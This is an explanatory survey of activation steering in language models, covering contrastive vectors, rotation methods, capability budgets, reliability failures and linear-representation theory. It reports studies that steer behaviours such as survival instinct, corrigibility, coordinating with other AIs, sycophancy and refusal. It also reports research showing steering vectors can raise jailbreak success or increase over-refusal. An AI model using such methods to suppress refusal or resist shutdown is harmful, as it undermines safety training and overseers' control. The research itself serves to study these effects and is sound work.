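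In a stronger test, Turner and colleagues checked whether adding a wedding vector disturbed unrelated text. They measured how well GPT-2-XL predicted sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them wedding-related. Adding the vector at layer 16 improved predictions on sentences about weddings and left predictions on the rest about the same.

Steering reduced toxicity only slightly. The test used 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and measured disfluency by how unlikely the output was according to another language model. For the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, steering reduced average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. For Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7.

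Sentiment was easier to change. OPT's success rate at continuing positive film reviews negatively rose from 17.5% to 43.2%, but disfluency also rose, from about 9 to 24.

### Contrastive Activation Addition

In Contrastive Activation Addition, Panickssery and colleagues added the same averaged vector to every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat:

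- coordinating with other AIs
- corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction
- hallucination
- myopia
- survival instinct
- sycophancy
- refusal

Panickssery and colleagues computed each vector from 290 to 1,000 questions and tested it on 50 others. To find the best layer, they tried every one at strengths of 1 and −1. The largest effects were around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. Activations grow through the network, so each layer may have its own best strength, and they acknowledge that using the same strengths at every layer could skew the comparison.

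The table gives results for the 13B model, steered at layer 13. Each score is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. The prompt is a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that encourages the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
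| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopia | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Adding the vector increased every behaviour except sycophancy, and subtracting it reduced all seven. The vector had a larger effect than the prompt on four behaviours, and combining the two had a larger effect than the prompt alone on five. Adding the vector also increased the same six behaviours when the prompt discouraged them. For example, a prompt telling the model to be accurate lowered its hallucination score to 0.47, and adding the vector raised it to 0.68.

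The label "survival instinct" appears to be reversed. The prompt meant to encourage survival instinct tells the model it is happy to be turned off. In the published sample answers, the 7B model agrees to be unplugged when the vector is added and refuses when it is subtracted. A high score therefore probably means the model accepts shutdown.

Steering clearly failed for sycophancy, where adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the score. The 7B model's score also fell, from 0.69 to 0.62 when the vector was added and to 0.54 when it was subtracted. The questions may be part of the reason. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model to choose the answers that match each behaviour, it reached only 44% accuracy on sycophancy, compared with at least 84% on the other six behaviours.

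The sycophancy vector did work in free text. When a user proposed eating dessert at every meal, the 7B model called it a great idea with the vector added at strength 2, but warned about sugar and calories with the vector subtracted. At strength 1, the average sycophancy rating that GPT-4 gave the model's answers rose from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10, which is still very low.

Vectors for other behaviours also had different effects in the two formats. The refusal vector raised the 7B model's multiple-choice score from 0.74 to 0.89 but left its free-text rating unchanged at 4.62. The myopia vector lowered the multiple-choice score from 0.75 to 0.73 but raised the free-text rating from 1.65 to 4.38. A vector's effect on multiple-choice answers is therefore weak evidence of its effect in conversation.

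To look for side effects, Panickssery and colleagues gave the steered 13B model ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem-solving. The model assigned an average probability of 0.63 to the correct answer without steering, and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. The largest drop came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which might have been expected to help. These tests used strengths of 1 and −1. Larger strengths visibly degraded the model's writing.

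Vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat training, also steered the chat version, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. The two versions' vectors were unusually similar between layers 7 and 15. Chat training apparently left these directions largely intact, so they must have formed earlier, when the model was trained to predict text.

Panickssery and colleagues also used the vectors to read activations without changing them. They coloured each token in the 7B model's answers by the cosine similarity between its activation at layer 13 and a vector. In a reply about whether to have a small cake now or a larger one later, "just a small one now" had positive similarity with the myopia vector, while the part where the model chose to wait had negative similarity. When the model declined to help hack a friend's Instagram account, "I cannot help" had positive similarity with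 the refusal vector.

These examples suggest that a steering vector can also work as a detector, but they include no recall or false positive rate. They also show that a vector's name can be misleading. The words describing the hack pointed away from refusal, even though they were the most harmful part of the text. A detector built on this vector might recognise when a model is refusing but miss a harmful request.

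### Rotating activations

Later layers rescale the activations they receive, so their output depends mostly on an activation's direction, not its length. Adding increasingly large multiples of v turns the activation towards v but never past it. Vu and Nguyen therefore treat steering as rotation and choose the angle directly.

Their method, Angular Steering, works in a plane. One axis, b₁, is the steering direction. The other, b₂, comes from the main way in which that direction varies across layers, adjusted to be perpendicular to b₁. If p is the part of the activation that lies in the plane, then rotating it to the angle θ gives:

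h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, suppose the first two entries of the activation (3, 4, 7) lie in the plane and the third stands for everything outside it. The part in the plane has length 5. Rotating it to 0° gives (5, 0, 7), to 90° gives (0, 5, 7), and to 180° gives (−5, 0, 7). The third entry and the overall length never change. The angle means the same at every layer even though the activations' lengths differ, so there is no need to tune a strength to their size.

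Vu and Nguyen applied the rotation before every attention and feedforward layer. As they increased the angle through a full circle, six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing, though the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Scores on general benchmarks remained mostly stable, except in Qwen2.5 3B, where they fell at angles between 160° and 280°.

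Those results come from an adaptive version that rotates only activations with a positive projection score. Without this restriction, the two 3B models often produced incoherent text. The choice of the second axis is a heuristic, and Vu and Nguyen note that it may not suit every behaviour or model.

Rotation gives smoother control, but it had little effect in a later comparison by Xenos and colleagues. On a test of expressing emotions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.5 out of 100 without steering, 18.1 with Angular Steering and 58.6 with Contrastive Activation Addition. Xenos and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they tuned each method's settings and counted only results with acceptable fluency and relevance.

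### Filtering the vector through a subspace

The rival method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, is the one that coped with skewed topics when Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced them. The directions it selects for the target concept, together with their combinations, form a subspace. The method keeps only the part of the contrast vector inside that subspace:

v′ = Pv

Here P is the matrix that discards everything outside the subspace. The method improves the vector, but it still adds a single vector at one layer. It changes the addition only by setting the strength as a fraction of each token's activation length, so the added vector scales with the activation.

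Xenos and colleagues compared the filtered vector with six other steering methods on three models and four kinds of task, and it scored highest in all 12 combinations. On *AxBench* concepts, it scored 0.84 out of 2 with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.48 for Contrastive Activation Addition. Much of the gain came from the filtering, since applying the filter to an ordinary mean difference raised *AxBench* scores by 0.28 to 0.36 across the three models. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher still on *AxBench*, at 1.03 for Gemma, but the filtered vector beat prompting on emotions, 89.4 to 76.7 out of 100.

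The filtered vector's performance also declined less over long conversations. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B through 20 turns on each of five concepts and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on topic. That share fell from 93% to 80% with the filtered vector and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. With Contrastive Activation Addition, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself.

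## Choosing layer and strength, and measuring the damage

Steering too weakly does nothing, and steering too strongly makes a model repeat itself or write nonsense. The useful range varies by vector, layer and model. Reporting the best of many settings also tends to overstate the effect, because part of that setting's lead may be luck. Raj (2026) addresses both problems in *How Far Can You Steer?* by capping how much general ability the model may lose and testing the chosen setting on questions not used to choose it.

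### A procedure for choosing the settings

Raj applied Contrastive Activation Addition to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5), using the same seven behaviours as Panickssery and colleagues. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the questions for each behaviour into three sets. For sycophancy, 900 questions make the vector, 300 validation questions guide the choice of settings, and 300 test questions wait until the end.
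2. Choose the layer on the validation questions. Raj steered at every layer with strengths of 1 and −1 and found the layer with the largest gap between the two. Raj then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each of the nine layers centred on it, and kept the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.
3. Set a capability budget, which is the largest loss of accuracy on general tests that the researcher will accept. Among the strengths that stay within it, choose the one with the largest effect on the behaviour. Zero is an allowed answer.
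4. Freeze the vector, layer and strength.
5. Measure the behaviour on the test questions and general ability on fresh questions. If the setting fails, report the failure instead of choosing again.

The budget covers three tests: MMLU for general knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science, and HellaSwag for picking a plausible continuation of a text. A setting passes only if the largest loss in the 95% confidence interval stays within the budget on all three tests. For example, a measured loss of 2 points fails a 3-point budget if the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

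Raj fixed the layer before checking general ability, so the procedure could miss a nearby layer that has almost the same effect and does less damage. But it does choose a layer for each model and behaviour. The best layers were between 11 and 16 in the three 32-layer models and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, so a layer number copied from Llama would have been too early for Qwen2.5.

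### Strength relative to the activation

Since a vector's effect depends on its length relative to the activation's, Raj first rescales the seven behaviours' vectors at each layer to the same length, m, and then reports the relative strength:

η = |α| × m / r

Here α is the steering strength and r is the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer. If m is 6 and r is 60, α = 2 gives η = 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. If r is 120 at a later layer and m is still 6, keeping η at 0.2 requires α = 4.

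Relative strength also connects addition to rotation. Adding a perpendicular vector with η = 0.2 turns an activation of average length by about 11 degrees. But η measures only the relative size of the added vector, so two directions with the same η can have very different effects on the text.

### How often the chosen settings held up

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering give 56 cases for each budget. A setting passed if its effect on the behaviour was clearly above zero on the test questions and it stayed within the budget on the fresh general questions.

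| Capability budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Survived | Share of nonzero cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

With the 1-point budget, the effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 nonzero cases, but only nine stayed within the budget. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the gain (the change in the average probability of the target answer) averaged 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, so luck in choosing the settings evidently contributed little. A typical setting might move that probability from 0.50 to about 0.62.

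Some settings may fail the 1-point budget because the tests are too small, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 40 of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 40 from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but the 95% interval for the change extends about 1.2 points either side of zero, so the setting fails. Testing against a 1-point budget therefore requires more questions.

### Would any push have done the same?

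A gain of 0.124 would mean little if any vector of the same size could produce it. Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind:

- **Random directions** have the same length as the contrast vector and test whether the size of the push explains the effect.
- **Label-shuffled vectors** come from the same examples, but with the positive and negative texts swapped at random in about half of the pairs. They test whether the effect depends on the labels.
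- **Matched-disruption directions** are random directions at adjusted strengths. Each changes the model's next-token predictions on 48 unrelated prompts by about as much as the contrast vector does, which tests whether general disruption explains the effect.

All three controls had average gains close to zero, so the learned direction matters. The contrast vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its random directions in 96% of settings, but the same percentile of its label-shuffled vectors in only 72.5%. Randomly swapping the labels usually leaves a small part of the real contrast in the vector, in either its original or the opposite direction. Rescaling the vector to full length enlarges that part, so a single shuffled vector can steer noticeably even though the effects average out across many. A researcher who tried only one shuffled vector could draw the wrong conclusion.

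### Damage outside the budget

A budget protects only the abilities that it measures. Raj took the settings chosen with the 3-point budget and ran two further tests.

One study used Wikipedia text to measure perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens that actually come next. Perplexity rose by 6.63% on average, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 6%. The increase was generally larger at higher relative strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

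The other test was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the budget. The evidence for any single setting is weak, because Raj used only 64 problems, each worth 1.6 points. The loss was clear in 14 of the 56 cases, but in the other 42 its confidence interval included zero. Averaging across cases reduces the noise, but less than it would with 56 independent tests, because every case used the same 64 problems.

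The loss is probably larger on GSM8K because the model must write out a solution, and one early mistake can spoil the answer. The three protected tests only require the model to choose among given options. A developer planning to steer a model that writes long answers should therefore include long answers in the budget.

### From multiple choice to free text

Panickssery and colleagues found that their refusal vector changed multiple-choice answers without changing the free-text rating. Raj found a similar mismatch with the frozen settings. The four models answered 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored each response from 0 to 4 without information about which model had written it or how Raj had steered that model.

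| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding it did not increase it. Hallucination scores rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, which is consistent with general damage to the model.

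Steering also sometimes kept Llama 3.1 from finishing its answer within 4,096 tokens, a problem that would not show up in multiple-choice tests. This happened on seven of 24 prompts with the refusal vector subtracted and on five of 24 with the hallucination vector added. Raj removed those prompts before scoring, so the table leaves out some of the worst results. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

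### Why the same vector fails on some prompts

Steering can make a behaviour more likely on average while making it less likely on many individual prompts. Suppose a vector raises the target answer's score, relative to the other answer, by 3 on six prompts and lowers it by 2 on the remaining four. The average change is +1, although the vector made the behaviour less likely on 40% of the prompts.

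Tan and colleagues were the first to examine this variation closely. For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the gap between the two answers' scores. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect. In several of the 40 datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. For some behaviours, including myopia, the slopes fell into two clusters, so the average described neither group well.

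Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat were usually easy to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat too (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that the model isn't the main source of the problem. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately. One average vector could then suit some questions and work against others.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same unreliability in Llama 2 7B Chat across 36 datasets. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. The researchers also found two warning signs in the activations used to make the vector.

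One is low agreement between the pair differences and the final vector. The other is overlap between the positive and negative activations along the contrast vector. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two groups' average projection scores, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 4 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1.5, d′ is 2. When both groups' scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, and a d′ of 1 to only 0.76. A low d′ therefore suggests that the direction will work poorly for detection as well as steering.

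Both measures take little extra compute because they reuse activations the researcher already has. They predicted which datasets had larger average effects and fewer effects in the wrong direction, but the evidence comes from one small model and multiple-choice questions.

In the longer thesis version of this work, posted in February 2026, steering moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way with each of Braun's seven prompt formats. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the pair differences agree much more closely but did not improve steering, so agreement is useful mainly for comparing behaviours that use the same prompt format.

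Braun concludes that a single fixed shift is too simple for some behaviours. As part of the evidence, the thesis shows that a trained linear classifier could separate the positive and negative activations even for behaviours that were hard to steer. However, Braun tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations used to train it. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and when there are more entries than examples, a linear classifier can generally separate any two groups, even if the labels are random. The result therefore doesn't show that these behaviours are easy to detect, and the classifier would have to be tested on new examples to find out whether it had learned to recognise them.

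### More examples and unfamiliar questions

Collecting more pairs to fix an unreliable vector stops helping fairly soon. Braun compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, so the match looks slightly better than it would with new data. Vectors for easily steered behaviours stabilised with fewer pairs.

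*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which based its figure of about 80 pairs on direct measurements of behaviour, also found that averaging over more pairs reduced the damage. Hao and colleagues tested the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. At a strength of 2, vectors from a single pair lowered MMLU scores by 31% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger one, relative to no steering. With 89 pairs, the smaller model's score was 3.7% higher than without steering and the larger model's was 8.4% lower. The larger model's writing stayed coherent at greater strengths, and they conclude from this that larger models resist damage better, but steering hurt the larger model's MMLU scores more. The same strength of 2 may also have been a relatively larger push in one model than in the other.

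They report that steering also worsened perplexity on almost every topic. They measured how likely the steered model was to produce the answers it had given without steering, so any change in the answers counts as harm, including the intended one. Raj's test on Wikipedia text is better evidence of damage because the text is independent of the model's usual answers.

On unfamiliar questions, Hao and colleagues found no clear steering effect in either model. They used 540 questions that DeepSeek R1 wrote to resemble real user requests, and another model rated the answers for behaviour and coherence. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked after adding an instruction to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Across datasets, the rank correlation between results on the original and altered prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69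 for Qwen.

These findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues' test was much easier. They kept the same multiple-choice format and added some text, while Hao and colleagues changed both the questions and the form of the answers. Raj tested a change of intermediate size by making sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and applying them to political questions, and vice versa. Steering moved answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but only nine of these effects were clearly different from zero. Where steering had clearly worked on the original subject, the median effect on the new subject was less than half as large.

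Tan and colleagues also found that transfer was weaker when the new prompt changed the model's usual behaviour more, although the correlation was only modest. This is a problem for steering, which is often meant to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show.

Hao and colleagues used an automated search to find inputs that reversed a steered model's answers. An ordinary user would be unlikely to type such odd inputs, but an attacker trying to defeat the steering could.

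### A vector for one trait can change jailbreak success

General tests can also miss damage to a model's safety training. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models (3 to 32 billion parameters) with vectors for nine traits, none of them refusal. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, both plain and inside two simple jailbreak templates, and counted how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

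With the plain requests, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, the changes were much larger, ranging from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase. Vectors for sycophancy, openness and self-awareness tended to make the jailbreaks more successful, while those for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights tended to make them less successful. Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect.

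Overlap with the refusal direction partly explains this pattern, though the trait names don't. Jailbreaks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against that direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it. For one template, cosine similarity with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation among vectors in five of the six models. It accounted for only 2% in the smallest model, although the relationship did hold there for the other template and for plain requests.

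Some steering that made models more resistant to jailbreaks also made them refuse more harmless requests. In the Qwen models, adding the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased these refusals, while adding the self-awareness vector reduced them. A developer who measured only jailbreak success might mistake a model that refuses too much for a safer one.

To test whether the overlap caused the changes, Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from each steering vector and steered again. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only about 15–25%. For Qwen 14B with one template, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap therefore contributes to the effect, but less than one would expect from the strong correlation. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may restore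 the removed component.

Overlap is an even weaker guide for other behaviours. Raj measured how steering one behaviour changed each of the other six, and found a rank correlation of 0.29 between cosine similarity and the change. Ignoring the signs reduced the correlation to 0.04, so similarity gave some indication of whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, but almost none of by how much. A small overlap with a sensitive direction therefore does not guarantee safety, and the only dependable check is to measure the behaviour.

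Li and colleagues attribute the rise in jailbreak success to steering rather than general damage, because scores on MMLU and a trivia test were, they say, virtually unchanged. But in their own figures, MMLU accuracy fell by as much as 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B and rose by as much as 12.3 in Qwen 7B. Each of the four Qwen models had the same trivia score, to one decimal place, with every vector, so steering may not have been active in that test. General damage alone would not easily explain why opposite vectors had opposite effects on jailbreaks, but these tests don't rule out that it contributed.

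### What a steering claim must state

A claim that a vector steers a behaviour should state:

- the model, the examples behind the vector, the layer and the tokens edited
- the strength relative to the usual activation length
- which data guided the choice of settings, and the results on data that did not
- the unsteered score, the average change and the share of prompts that moved the wrong way
- the results for control vectors and for a plain instruction in the prompt, which steered better than vectors on *AxBench*
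- the capability budget, the tests it covers and the results on at least one test outside it
- the effect on free text, including answers that never finish
- any change in jailbreak success and in refusals of harmless requests

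## Testing whether a direction stands for a concept

A contrast vector can outperform its controls and do little damage without representing the concept it is named after. This may not matter for steering, as long as the output changes as intended, but it matters more for detection. If a "harmfulness" direction actually tracks angry language, it will flag a furious customer's complaint and miss a polite request for help poisoning someone.

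### Four claims behind one name

Someone who reports a "truth direction" in a model could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Separation:** true and false statements score differently along the direction | Projection scores on new statements, ideally about new topics | Whether the model does anything with the difference, and what else differs between the groups |
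| **Use:** the direction affects how the model treats statements | Adding or removing it changes the model's verdicts more than matched controls do | Whether the model relies on it in ordinary text, since adding a vector can create activations that no prompt produces |
| **Meaning:** the direction stands for truth and nothing else | Separation and steering both survive when truth and its usual companions come apart, and unrelated behaviour stays the same | Companions that nobody thought to test |
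| **Linearity:** concepts in general are directions that scale and add | Across many concepts, longer vectors strengthen the same effect and sums of vectors combine their effects | Concepts, strengths and combinations outside the test |

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which models represent some concepts approximately this way, from a strong version that covers all or nearly all concepts. The weak version is a good reason to try a contrast vector on a new concept, but the vector still needs testing because that concept may not be represented as a direction. Even if the strong version were true, the examples used to build the vector might have picked out the wrong concept.

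The hypothesis is attractive because, in the ideal case described in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the projection score measures a concept's strength and unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, so steering one doesn't affect the others.

### True and false statements

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested separation, use and part of meaning on simple factual statements. It used templates to make lists of true and false sentences, including translations ("The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'"), comparisons of two numbers, and claims that a city is in a certain country. Some lists had a second version with "not" in every sentence.

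To find where a model might represent whether a statement is true, Marks and Tegmark asked Llama 2 13B to label statements TRUE or FALSE. They copied single activations from a run ending with the true claim that Toronto is in Canada into a run ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. This moved the answer towards TRUE at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the point where the model answers. They concentrated on the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but does not yet have to answer.

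Probes trained only on number comparisons labelled the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in both Llama 2 13B and 70B. The two lists share almost no subject matter, so the probes can't have relied on topic words.

A "truth" direction could instead represent likelihood, because false statements are usually also unlikely text. Negated statements help distinguish the two. Among countries that could follow "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigns the highest probability to France, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89.

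Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no factual claim and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the ordinary translations, where truth and probability correlated at 0.95, but did worse than chance on some lists where the two diverged. The probes trained on factual statements must therefore have picked up something besides likelihood.

The choice of examples still mattered. In the 13B model, the direction from false to true "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model the two directions were the same. In the smaller model, a contrast vector made from only one kind of comparison could score false statements of the other kind as more true than true ones.

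For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark added each vector at the end of false translations and subtracted it at the end of true ones. A score of 0 means no effect. A score of 1 means that the model called a false statement TRUE as confidently as it did genuinely true ones, or the reverse. These are the results for the 13B model:

| Source of the vector | Mean difference: false to true | Mean difference: true to false | Probe weights: false to true | Probe weights: true to false |
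|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Vectors from city names changed the model's verdicts about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses these directions. But the last row complicates any claim about what the directions mean, because the mean difference between likely and unlikely text also changed the verdicts, even though probes trained on the same text were unreliable truth detectors. The test used ordinary translations, where the true statements are nearly always the likely ones, so it couldn't show whether a vector had changed truth or likelihood. Steering on negated statements would have distinguished the two better.

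The table also shows a case where detection improved but steering weakened. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" list made probes more accurate on translations but cut the mean difference's false-to-true effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it. They add that their statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so the direction might still stand for "commonly believed" rather than "true".

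### Why reading and steering may need different vectors

As on *AxBench*, the probe weights in the 13B model classified about as well as the mean difference but steered much worse. Marks and Tegmark attribute the worse steering to the way a probe adjusts its direction to cancel interference from other concepts.

Suppose truth adds t × (1, 0) to an activation, where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Suppose familiarity adds f × (1, 1), where f has the same distribution in both groups. The activation is then (t + f, f), and the contrast vector is (2, 0).

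Suppose a statement's activation is (t + f, f), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f measures familiarity. The projection onto (1, 0) is t + f, so a familiar false statement with f = 3 scores 2 and an unfamiliar true one with f = −3 scores −2, which ranks the false statement higher. The dot product with (1, −1) is t, because the familiarity terms cancel. Training a probe to separate true statements from false ones would therefore favour (1, −1).

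For steering, (1, 0) is the better vector because adding it changes only truth. Adding (1, −1), which equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), raises truth by 2 but also lowers familiarity by 1. When concepts overlap, the vector that detects a concept most accurately is therefore different from the one that steers it with the fewest side effects.

A researcher can make the contrast vector a better detector by multiplying it by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which describes how their entries vary together within each group. Marks and Tegmark applied this correction only when the test statements came from the same list as the examples. On a new list, they used the plain mean difference, since a correction fitted to one list may not suit another.

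### A formal definition

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive a similar split from the model's last step, which turns the final activation into word probabilities. Their theorems connect three existing meanings of "linear": pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ along a common direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

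Here, a concept means something that can vary by itself, such as the gender of a word. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, because a word can't be changed into both French and Russian at once.

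Let h be the final activation and w the vector that the model stores for each output word. Softmax gives both words' probabilities the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (w_queen − w_king)

If "woman" minus "man" and "reine" minus "roi" point the same way as "queen" minus "king", then one direction, r, measures gender for all these pairs. To change gender and nothing else, a researcher needs a steering vector s that satisfies two conditions:

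- s · r > 0, so that adding s makes "queen" likelier relative to "king"
- s · r′ = 0 for the measuring direction r′ of every separable concept, so that adding s leaves, for example, the balance between French and English alone

The truth example meets both conditions because the steering vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the measuring direction for truth, (1, −1), and 0 with the measuring direction for familiarity, (0, 1).

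Park and colleagues also show that ordinary angles at this step need not be meaningful. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all the probabilities the same but can change the cosine similarities between concepts. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not by itself make unrelated concepts perpendicular. They therefore replace the usual dot product with one based on the covariance of the word vectors. With the right choice of this new product, separable concepts become perpendicular and the measuring and steering vectors coincide.

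"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including verb forms, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. Word pairs pointed in a common direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia text from Spanish, while the gender direction did not. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five.

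These results support separation and use for many concepts. They also come closer to establishing meaning than most steering tests do, because the experiments check that other concepts don't change. But the results apply only to the last step, and most contrast vectors act in the middle layers. Nguyen and Leng (2025) object in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that the method also needs pairs of single-token words, which rules out many complex concepts. Their alternative estimates directions from differences between activations.

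In a sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues extended the definition to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the evidence from both papers, arguing that the perpendicular directions they report appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. This is plausible because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Finding that the directions for two concepts are perpendicular is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the concepts as independent.

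*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Angles carry information if only rotations are acceptable changes of coordinates, but not if any invertible matrix is.

Evidence suggests that angles are informative in practice. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one model's activation at the word "France", rotated and rescaled it, and substituted it for another model's activation at "Germany". The second model then completed "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris". Across 12 models, such transfers had a median accuracy of 41%, compared with 55% when the second model received its own "France" activation. Rotating and uniformly rescaling activations preserves every angle between them, and more flexible mappings rarely did better. But the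 experiment moved whole activations, so it doesn't show that any single direction has a particular meaning.

A direction may also not be able to stand for only one concept. An activation with 4,096 entries allows at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a model could store exponentially more concepts than it has neurons, in a form that linear probes can still read. Some of those concepts' directions would have to overlap, so the projection score for one concept would partly depend on others.

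### Concepts that need more than one direction

Days of the week are hard to fit on a line because Sunday comes just before Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days, and also the months, as circles in calendar order. They found these circles with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary.

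One direction can't capture a circle. If Monday is at the top of a circle of radius 1, the projection scores along Monday's direction are:

| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
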